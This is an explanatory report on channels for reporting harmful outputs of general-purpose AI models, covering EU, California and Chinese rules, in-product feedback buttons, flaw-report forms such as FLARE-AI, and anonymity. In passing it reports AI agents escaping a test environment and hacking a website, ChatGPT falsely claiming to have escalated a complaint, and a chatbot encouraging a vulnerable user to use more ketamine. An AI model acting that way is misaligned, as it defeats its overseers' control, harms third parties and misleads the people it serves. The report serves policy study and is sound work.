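# End-user reporting channels for harmful outputs of general-purpose AI models

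## What a reporting channel is and which rules call for one

A reporting channel is any route by which someone can tell a company or another body about a harmful output of an AI system. The systems covered here run on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do many tasks and are built into many products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider, and the person who uses the finished product is the end user. End users can press a thumbs-down button, fill in a report form, send an e-mail, or use a public registry or a government portal. Some of these routes take anonymous reports, while others ask for a name.

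Providers use the reports to find faults in their products. Some regulators also hope that reports from outside the company might give early warning of catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Whether reports can do that or only bring in everyday complaints depends first on what counts as a report and who has to read it.

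The public learned from a 2025 New York Times investigation that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of an emotionally vulnerable man and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine. He later said that the crisis had nearly cost him his life. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites the case among the health risks of chatbots. A user who wants to report such an answer can click the thumbs-down button under it or use a reporting option elsewhere in the product. ChatGPT's provider, OpenAI, also has a web form for illegal content, which it set up for EU law. California runs a state portal for AI incidents, but it does not cover incidents like this one. The user could also tell a doctor, but the doctor has no obvious place to pass the information on.

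### Six kinds of report

People use "report" for at least six different things, and much of the confusion about what reporting can achieve comes from running them together.

| Kind | Who makes it | What that person or company asserts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | End user | The answer was good or bad, with no claim of harm | Provider |
| Safety flag | End user, inside the product | The output is harmful or illegal | Provider |
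| Notice | Any person or organisation | A specific item is illegal content | The service that stores the item, under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) |
| Flaw report | Often a researcher or a skilled user | The system has a weakness that others can reproduce, whether or not it has hurt anyone | Provider, or a public registry |
| Serious-incident report | Provider | Its model played a part in an event that caused grave harm | Public authorities |
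| Whistleblowing | Employee or contractor | The employer is running or hiding a risk | A regulator, an internal channel or the public |

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller she may take in a day, and the answer is three times too high. She notices because she has the packet in front of her, and she presses thumbs-down. That is a rating, and unless somebody reads the conversation, the provider cannot tell it from a thumbs-down on a dull birthday poem. If she instead opens the reporting menu and marks the answer as dangerous, she has made a safety flag, because she has told the provider that the answer is dangerous.

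Her flag would make a poor notice under the DSA, the EU's law on online intermediaries. A person who sends a notice has to explain why the item is illegal. The DSA defines illegal content widely, as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, but a mistaken dose may well break neither. A pharmacist might instead ask the model the same question fifty times and find that it gets the dose wrong whenever the question mentions a child's weight. Sending that finding to the company would count as a flaw report. Anyone there could rerun the test, and the finding would matter even if no child had yet taken a wrong dose.

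If a patient does take the dose and is hospitalized, the provider may have to file its own report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories have 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health and 10 days to report a death. The patient's family cannot file that report for the provider, but what they tell the provider can trigger the deadline, which runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

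A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, is harder to classify when someone posts it on social media. A working jailbreak contains everything a flaw report needs, since any reader can try it, but the post is addressed to the public, including people who would like to use it. Provider staff may find the post, and the Code expects signatories to consider monitoring for such posts, but in that case nobody has reported the flaw to them. If the same person sends the prompt to the provider's security address, that is a flaw report. If somebody believes the post itself is illegal, a notice about it goes to the social network that hosts it, not to the model's provider.

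Whether a report counts as whistleblowing depends on where the information came from. An OpenAI engineer who flags a bad answer on her phone at home is reporting as an end user. If she tells a regulator that her managers have ignored a thousand such flags, she is using knowledge from her work and needs protection that an ordinary user does not.

### What the EU Code of Practice expects of providers

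In post-market monitoring, a provider gathers information about how a model behaves and what effects it has after release. For general-purpose models, EU rules tie this monitoring closely to systemic risk. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects that can spread through the products other companies build on them. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

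*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how a provider can meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and its monitoring methods are examples. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers reporting. Meta is not listed. Signatories can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

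Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring. Signatories commit to gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and to "take into account" eleven example methods for doing so. The first three are ways for people to report something: collecting end-user feedback, "providing (anonymous) reporting channels", and providing forms for incidents or serious incidents. The fourth is bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. The other seven don't require user reports. They include watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use, analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs while preserving privacy, and collecting information about breaches of the usage rules.

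A signatory that considered an anonymous channel and decided against it, with reasons, could plausibly say that it had taken the method into account. The monitoring also has a limited purpose, which is to help signatories judge whether a systemic risk is still acceptable and whether they need to update the model report they file with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Code singles out four such risks, including chemical and biological weapons. A credible report that a model had helped somebody culture a pathogen would be relevant to these judgments, but even a thousand complaints about wrong train times would not be.

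Some commitments in the same measure are firmer, but they protect a small group. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models. They must not retaliate against those evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find, so long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as following the provider's public disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The Code does not extend this protection to end users who find the same flaws.

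Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to consider the same eleven methods and to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, downstream companies and other third parties to report relevant information about serious incidents to the provider or the authorities, by "informing such third parties of direct reporting channels, if available". A signatory therefore has to tell people about a channel that exists, but the measure does not oblige it to open one.

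The provider's own reports have tighter deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses. Samwald and colleagues say signatories should collect such information beforehand because, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the details of what led up to it may be scattered or overwritten. This is probably the best argument in the Code for taking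 small user reports seriously, since a report that looks trivial may turn out to be part of the history of a later incident.

Measure 8.3 covers employees separately. Its signs of a healthy risk culture, again given as examples, include internal channels that staff use and managers act on, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

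### The laws of the EU, California and China

Three laws go further than the Code by creating a channel or requiring someone to create one. They differ in what people may report and in what the recipient must then do.

Article 16 of the DSA applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. As Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms* sets out, they must let "any individual or entity" notify them electronically of specific items that the person considers illegal, through a mechanism that is easy to find and use. The reporter does not need an account. The legal text from the Council of the EU gives a notice four elements:

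- an explanation of why the item is illegal
- its exact electronic location, such as a web address
- the reporter's name and e-mail address, except for certain sexual offences against children
- a statement that the reporter believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The service has to confirm receipt if it has the reporter's contact details, decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way, tell the reporter what it decided and how to contest it, and disclose any use of automation in the decision.

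A notice also has legal force, unlike a thumbs-down. Hosting services are not liable for illegal material that users store with them as long as they do not know about it, and the DSA forbids governments to impose a general duty to look for it. A notice counts as knowledge if it lets a diligent provider see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The provider must then quickly remove the material or block access to it, or lose its protection from liability. Article 18 also requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

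California's channel is for much rarer events. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025. It has the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) run a channel where developers of the most powerful models, and any member of the public, can report a "critical safety incident". The portal is open. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, reports through it are confidential. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for only four things in a report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

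Most people would fail the second of those. The statute limits critical safety incidents to events such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The case of the man with the ketamine would fall far short. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in the state's view, even this much more alarming incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

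SB 53 also treats developers and the public differently. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. Of the three laws, SB 53 is the only one with a channel built for catastrophic incidents, and the only one that lets officials ignore public reports. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, so public reports it didn't review would be missing even from the totals.

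This may change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists triage, the sorting of incoming information about incidents, among the choices California faces in putting the law into practice. It also notes that SB 53 had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Eight days later, on 18 November 2026, the state released recommendations, not yet law, that would expand incident reporting and let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

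China has required providers of public generative AI services to take complaints since 15 August 2023, when the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect. Article 15 obliges providers to set up convenient portals for complaints and reports, publish their procedure and time limits for replying, handle submissions promptly, and tell the public the outcome. Article 18 also lets users complain to the authorities. The measures set no threshold of harm and do not list what a complaint must contain. The grounds for complaint are far wider than in Europe, because the measures ban content that harms the nation's image or incites the overthrow of the socialist system, along with content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Chinese complaint portals therefore serve both safety and censorship, and the number of reports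 they receive would not show how many concern each.

### Whether Article 16 covers a private chat answer

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first time it had put a generative AI service in the law's most demanding tier. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, four months from notification according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. It must then assess the systemic risks listed in the DSA, which include illegal content, public health and harm to minors, submit to independent audits, and give vetted researchers access to data.

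It remains unclear whether a user can send an Article 16 notice about something ChatGPT wrote in a private conversation. Article 16 binds hosting services of every size, so its application depends on whether OpenAI is a hosting service, and for which material, rather than on the designation. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user has supplied and asked the service to keep. The user supplies the prompt, but the model produces the answer. Lorente and Gardhouse, who think that the DSA does apply to ChatGPT, accept that outputs fall outside this definition. In their view, the hosted content is the prompts, which OpenAI stores so that users can return to their conversations, and custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build and share. On that view, someone could send a notice about a custom GPT that its maker designed to produce illegal hate speech,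 but it is not clear that they could send one about the hate speech itself.

Other lawyers doubt even that. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the law's three categories of intermediary, including hosting. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not fully answer him, because the DSA calls a search engine an intermediary service without placing it in one of the three categories, and scholars still disagree about whether it is a host. The designation also may not cover the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that it rests on search, and compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages.

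The privacy of the conversation is a weaker objection than it looks, because the DSA's definition of hosting requires only storage. Public availability is part of the definition of an online platform, but a cloud drive that nobody else can see is still a host. Article 16 also covers "specific items of information" on the service without repeating the condition that a user must have provided them. If OpenAI is a host because it stores prompts, someone reporting an answer could argue that the answer is also an item on its service. I doubt a court would accept this, since the liability protection that gives notices their effect covers only information from users.

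Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), agree that the DSA fits generative AI badly but would still apply it, or a regime modelled on it. Providers would have to manage risks and act on notices, and in exchange they would get the liability protection that hosts have. Those terms are generous to a company whose own model wrote the illegal text. They also leave a practical problem, because removing a post from a social network deals with the post, but deleting an answer from one user's chat history doesn't stop the model from producing it again for someone else. China's measures avoid both difficulties. They hold providers responsible as producers of the content, and Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to remove it and to correct the problem by means such as further training of the model.

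OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16 and states that staff may remove or restrict content as a result. A user in the EU can therefore send a notice about a chat answer, but cannot be sure of a legal right to a decision on it. Even a clear right might not have helped the man whose chatbot encouraged him to stop his medication, because the form is only for illegal content and bad medical advice is not always illegal.

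## How a user's report is made, from thumbs-down to shared report forms

The man whose chatbot encouraged him to take more ketamine could have reported the answer without leaving the conversation. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user reports a message by tapping the thumbs-down under it, choosing "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and following the prompts. The steps are the same on the website and in the phone apps. The first tap alone sends only a rating, so a user has to continue to the third step to send a safety flag.

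### Routes in the main assistants

ChatGPT has other ways to report material outside a user's own conversations. A conversation shared by link has a "Report" option on its page. A custom GPT has separate options for reporting one conversation and the GPT as a whole, so the user has to decide where the problem lies. OpenAI also has a web form, wider in scope than a DSA notice, for reporting any of these, or posts in its user forums, that may break its Terms of Use or the law.

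Claude's thumbs-down button is in the toolbar under each answer. According to *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a tutorial by the software vendor Guideflow, it opens a window with a drop-down list of issue types and a box for details. Anthropic's usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs through that button or by e-mail. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* also lists a form for outputs that break its rules or local law, a "report" button on shared chats, and an e-mail address for safety issues. Anthropic wants those e-mails to include enough detail to replicate the problem, which makes them in effect flaw reports.

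The same page links to a form for reporting universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful questions. Anthropic limits the form to jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. The form is meant specifically for catastrophic misuse, but it depends on people who know how to break safeguards, because an ordinary user is unlikely to come across a universal jailbreak by accident.

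In Gemini, a signed-in user clicks "Bad response" and can then choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason and add comments, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. To make a legal complaint, the user chooses "Report legal issue" from a different menu under the same answer. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can mark an answer as bad but cannot add comments or attach files.

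How users report a Copilot response depends on the version. As of late 2024, according to Microsoft's *How can Copilot help you?*, the version for individuals had a flag icon under each response, and app users could press and hold an answer and choose "Report". In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, the thumbs buttons open a feedback pane. A separate "Send Feedback" option in the three-dot menu lets users send a compliment, a suggestion or a problem report (Posey, 2025, *Posey's Tips & Tricks*).

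Grok users can report an output by clicking the three dots and choosing "Report Issue", or by writing to the support address, according to the *Acceptable Use Policy* of SpaceXSI (better known as xAI). For intimate images that show someone without their consent, the user then picks "Non-consensual intimate content" and fills in a form, according to xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*. For Grok output posted on the social network X, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, points people to X's own reporting tools. Meta AI also had a feedback mechanism in March 2025, when Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected it for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026).

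Organisations that pay for these tools can turn off some of the ways users report outputs. Microsoft says IT administrators can remove the thumbs buttons from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Administrators of Anthropic's developer console can do the same, according to *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console*. OpenAI keeps the thumbs-down off in its Playground, a page where developers try out models, until the account owner turns it on. Office workers and developers may therefore have no button for reporting a harmful answer.

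### What travels with a report

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually sends the provider much more than the rating. The table below summarizes the disclosures in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the Google and Microsoft feedback pages.

| Product | What the provider gets | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
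| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | No period given |
| Claude | The entire conversation, including custom styles and preferences, but no raw content from connected services such as Google Drive | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini | The conversation, included files, and personal content that Gemini took from connected apps | Up to 3 years |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The prompt and the answer; chat history, files and logs only if the user agrees | No period given |

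The conversation is the most useful part of a report for anyone investigating it. If the woman with the painkiller question flags the answer, the provider can see how she phrased her question and whether she had mentioned her weight or another medicine earlier in the conversation. But conversations that end in serious harm are often the most private ones. To file a report, the man with the ketamine would have had to share everything he had told the chatbot in that conversation about his medication and his state of mind. In ChatGPT, this would also have made the conversation available for training, because OpenAI may train on conversations attached to feedback even if the user has opted out.

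Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback separately from the user's account. Google says that specially trained teams review user feedback, and Microsoft (2026) says that operations teams do this for Copilot for individuals. Workplace users have less privacy from their employer, whose IT administrator can read feedback with the employee's name on it and can delete it.

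Most of the products that Frik and colleagues studied gave users no notice of what data would be sent with their feedback, who would see it or what would happen next. Where there was a notice, it often appeared only after the user clicked the thumb, and sometimes after the vote had already been sent. Many of the 13 test users expected the provider to receive the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned other data, such as location or purchase history.

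### What people do when the harm looks serious

Frik and colleagues, from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay, studied whether people can find and understand these buttons. eBay funded the work, employs two of the four authors and plans to adopt some of the recommendations. Starting from rankings of popular websites, apps and AI tools, the team inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback mechanism, including Yelp's AI assistant and Walmart's customer service. The team included only free products in English, many from large companies. The share without any channel is probably higher among the smaller products that other firms build on the same models.

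The other 32 products collected feedback, but mostly about quality. Their lists of preset complaints always covered matters such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, and a user might have to open a second menu to find these options. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three of 12 products against 11 usability criteria. They complained of jargon such as "overactive refusal" and of menus that offered "Report" without specifying what it was for. Reporting a legal issue usually took more steps and more reading than reporting anything else.

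The researchers then tested a clickable prototype with 13 American eBay customers aged 36 to 70. Each customer imagined a problem with an eBay AI feature, such as a biased or offensive answer, and showed how they would tell the company about it while thinking aloud. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the problem seemed more serious, some instead searched the menus for a reporting option or a link to customer support. They saw the thumbs as a way of voting and did not expect a form behind them. Some expected, or at least wanted, to tell the chatbot itself, which they thought would allow a longer exchange. Telling the chatbot is a poor substitute for a report unless the provider has connected it to its reporting system. ChatGPT, for example, has falsely claimed to have escalated a user's complaint.

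If this behaviour is common, some people with the most serious reports won't look where ChatGPT and Claude have put the safety route. A flag icon, which Copilot and Grok have used, may not solve this. When the researchers put a flag beside the thumbs, some participants could not see how it differed from thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs for every kind of issue and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu, where people with a serious complaint tend to look.

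The wording of the options also caused problems. "Unsafe" made participants think mainly of physical danger, not harassment or bullying. People who chose "Harmful or unsafe" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and several doubted that they could judge whether something broke the law. ChatGPT's "Safety or Legal concern" option combines both difficult ideas. Frik and colleagues suggest merging the harm categories into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". That would be easier for users but would make triage harder, since an obscene joke and instructions for a nerve agent could arrive under the same heading. They also advise a separate channel for particularly serious issues, which would matter more if providers merged the labels.

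This small study had people imagine problems with a shopping site. It shows that people miss the thumbs but does not count how many participants did.

Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2025) analyses a survey about ChatGPT's feedback features. Frik and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the design encourages simple, frequent feedback about performance and discourages users from discussing problems or giving input together. Cooper and Zafiroglu recommend exploring more participatory methods, which might better capture ethical and social concerns. Users' isolation also affects safety reports, since a hundred people could flag the same wrong dose without learning about one another, and only OpenAI could notice the pattern.

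### Twelve forms for the same flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to leave the product and look for the right form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, with two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic. The others include public databases of AI incidents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software companies handle security flaws. The forms differ most visibly in length. In the table, a range means that some fields appear only after certain answers.

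| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form on the Bugcrowd platform | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, form on the HackerOne platform | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| OpenAI, content report | Safety incidents in OpenAI systems | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any AI system | 7 | 19 |
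| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Incidents in any AI system | 15 | 53 |

Report forms use different categories. Some classify a problem by the harm it causes, while others use the type of flaw or the attacker's tactics, and two of the incident-tracking organisations have each developed their own list of harms. Someone reporting a single jailbreak may therefore have to classify it in three different ways. Even one company's rules can be hard to follow. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and sends people with complaints about content elsewhere.

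Many forms also leave out the information recipients most need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and the user's location, which determines which law applies. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that changes how quickly they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

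Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who finds a weakness therefore has to notify each company separately. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. This is a rough estimate by people promoting a remedy, but the number of fields on the forms makes it believable. Many researchers did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic reporting routes existed, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

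### FLARE-AI's eight steps

FLARE-AI, short for "Flaw Reporting for AI", is the remedy: an open-source website where anyone can fill in one form and send the result to many recipients. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while building it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has eight steps, and step 1 consists of three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
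- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the question about child abuse material, the form ends the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime, even as evidence. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. The other two answers determine which questions follow and whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The pharmacist who found that a model miscalculates children's doses would answer no to all three questions, and so would not have to fill in fields about an attacker's aims and resources.

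Step 2 covers the affected system and the reporter's optional contact details. Later questions cover the kind of harm, the people it affects and the evidence. Only six fields are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. The full path has about 30 fields, including instructions for reproducing the flaw and a session identifier that helps the developer find the right logs. The reporter also rates severity separately for individuals and for society, which academics had asked for because a problem such as a model's flattery may look minor in one conversation but become severe across millions.

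In step 8 the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should get it. Based on the earlier answers, the software suggests sending it to the developer of any model the reporter named, to CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, and to the incident databases for harm that has already happened. FLARE-AI produces the report in a machine-readable format, can convert it to the layout that a given recipient uses, and by default keeps no copy.

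The paper describes automatic delivery of reports to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But when the site launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the site gave the reporter a list of suitable recipients and a file to send them. One connection is to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate the repair of security flaws. Experts there review each report and, if warranted, arrange for the affected companies to be notified, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This connection may be more useful than a long list of recipients, because CERT/CC can contact every affected company itself. FLARE-AI does not prepare filings for regulators such as the EU's AI Office,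 so a provider cannot use it to meet its deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

### Short forms and long ones

During the consultations, security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that long forms with many compulsory fields would discourage people from reporting. The organisations that receive reports wanted more detail so that they could sort the reports and reproduce the flaws. A seven-field form takes little time, but a report that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer leaves Anthropic unsure which model, version and mode produced it, and whether it came through Anthropic's own website or another company's product. MITRE's 53-field form could supply most of those details if the reporter knows them and completes the form.

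FLARE-AI's compromise is a small set of required questions, others that appear only when relevant, and "unknown" as a permitted answer. Frik and colleagues take a similar view of feedback buttons inside products. They would make everything after the thumbs rating optional, because users who think details are required may leave without even voting. One of their testers worried instead that the word "optional" would lead people to skip the details. Most testers liked a short list of preset complaints with a text box for details, but many said they probably wouldn't bother to attach a screenshot.

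Neither team measured completion rates for short and long forms. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research, and they consulted experts, not ordinary users. Each extra field plausibly reduces the number of reports, but the evidence here comes from reporters' own accounts of their behavior.

Software can remove part of the conflict by filling in the details. When a user flags a response inside ChatGPT or Gemini, the software attaches the conversation, so the user only has to indicate that something is wrong. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for something similar in outside forms, such as an automatically generated link to the session instead of a typed description. These features help only people who have the conversation in front of them. A hospital attacked with AI-written malware has no conversation to flag, and on a form like FLARE-AI's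 it might have to answer "unknown" when asked which system was involved.

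## Anonymous, confidential and named reports

Some people who could complete a report form still won't send it because they don't want the recipient to know who they are. People often blur the distinction between anonymous, confidential and named reports. The recipient of an anonymous report cannot tell who sent it. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but promises not to tell others. A named report identifies the sender, and the recipient makes no promise about who else may learn their identity.

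A confidential reporter has to trust the recipient, who might reveal the reporter's identity by choice, through a data breach or under a court order. An anonymous reporter doesn't need that trust if the channel really is anonymous. Leaving the name field blank gives little protection if the website requires a login or records the sender's network address.

### Why a safety flag fits none of the three

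A safety flag sent from inside a chatbot is not anonymous, because the sender has usually logged in and the flag includes the conversation. Some providers later separate the feedback from the account, but the conversation may still contain identifying details, such as the name of the sender's doctor or where the sender works. The flag is not clearly confidential either, because the sender often cannot tell who will read it.

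A flag sent from a user's account isn't really a named report either, because the person who pressed the button may not be the person who signed up. Suppose a student sees on his flatmate's laptop that a chatbot has been helping the flatmate grow a dangerous bacterium. If the student flags the answer on that laptop, the provider receives a flag from the flatmate's account and sends any reply to the flatmate.

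The student would do better with a form outside the product, but few of those accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed for FLARE-AI do:

- Anthropic's vulnerability form on HackerOne
- CERT/CC's form for security flaws
- the AI Incident Database

OpenAI's two forms and Google's form do not allow anonymous reports. The Anthropic and CERT/CC forms accept only vulnerabilities, so they suit a researcher reporting a jailbreak better than a student reporting a frightening experience. The AI Incident Database would accept the student's report, whichever company's model was involved. But the database is public, and Longpre and colleagues do not list it among the eight systems that coordinate with other organisations, so the report might never reach the provider.

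FLARE-AI lets people write and download a report without identifying themselves, but they still have to send it to someone, and most recipients in the survey do not offer anonymity on their own forms. AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that it was often unclear whether a channel allowed anonymity, and that uncertainty alone may deter nervous reporters.

### The DSA's rule on names

The DSA lists the reporter's name and e-mail address among the elements of a notice, which appears at first sight to rule out anonymous notices under EU law. The text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman makes an exception only for information that the reporter considers to involve offences under Articles 3 to 7 of the EU's directive on child sexual abuse.

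Daniel Holznagel argues in Verfassungsblog's *Follow Me to Unregulated Waters!* (2024) that platforms misapply the rule. Article 16 requires platforms to "enable and to facilitate" notices containing these elements, but does not require them to reject notices without them. The law's preamble states that the mechanism "should allow, but not require" reporters to identify themselves. Yet when Holznagel examined TikTok's form for illegal content, it required a legal name as a signature, a legal jurisdiction, an explanation and, from people who had not logged in, an e-mail address. TikTok also warned reporters about the consequences of unfounded reports.

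Reporting the same post for breaking TikTok's own rules required none of this. Holznagel describes a person who opens the legal form, is scared by the questions, goes back and clicks "Hate and harassment" instead. TikTok then treats the report as a claim that the post broke its own rules, and the reporter may lose the DSA's guarantees, such as the right to contest the decision. Holznagel thinks that such a report may still legally count as a notice. He found similar faults at Facebook, Instagram and X, and thought LinkedIn was worse and YouTube and Pinterest were better.

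The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, also reads the law as allowing anonymous reports. According to its *GDPR and DSA how they interact* (2025), hosting services should let people report anonymously unless the service needs their identity to verify the claim. For example, a woman who reports an intimate picture of herself may have to show that she is the person in it. If the service has to reveal her identity to those affected, it should tell her beforehand. The EDPB (2026) reports that some respondents to its consultation welcomed this approach as protecting reporters' privacy and safety.

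The exception for child abuse material has led to enforcement. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), opened investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn on 2 December 2025. It had reason to suspect that neither let people report such material anonymously and that the design of both might deter people from reporting content as illegal. The regulator can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover.

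Meta's changes have reduced the effort of reporting more than the fear of it. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting on Facebook and Instagram legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), the tools will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. It will also fill in the names of logged-in users, which saves typing but makes their reports named by default.

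These arguments matter for AI providers only where Article 16 applies, and it is unsettled whether it covers answers in a private chat. Where it does apply, Holznagel and the EDPB give users a good argument that OpenAI's content form should not require a name.

### Does anonymity bring in graver reports?

Supporters of anonymous channels argue that some people who know about serious misuse keep quiet out of fear, and that anonymity removes this fear and so leads to more reports of grave harm. Each step of this argument needs some qualification.

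The fears are plausible. A user who has got nerve-agent instructions out of a model by trying jailbreaks has probably broken the provider's rules and could lose their account. Someone who regrets using a chatbot to help a criminal group write malware would be confessing to a crime by reporting it. The student with the flatmate might fear violence. Uncertainty about whether reporting is allowed can also keep people quiet. In a 2025 survey by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, one insider wanted above all to be certain that sharing information was "authorized and appropriate". Anonymity would not provide that certainty, though the survey covered company insiders, not users.

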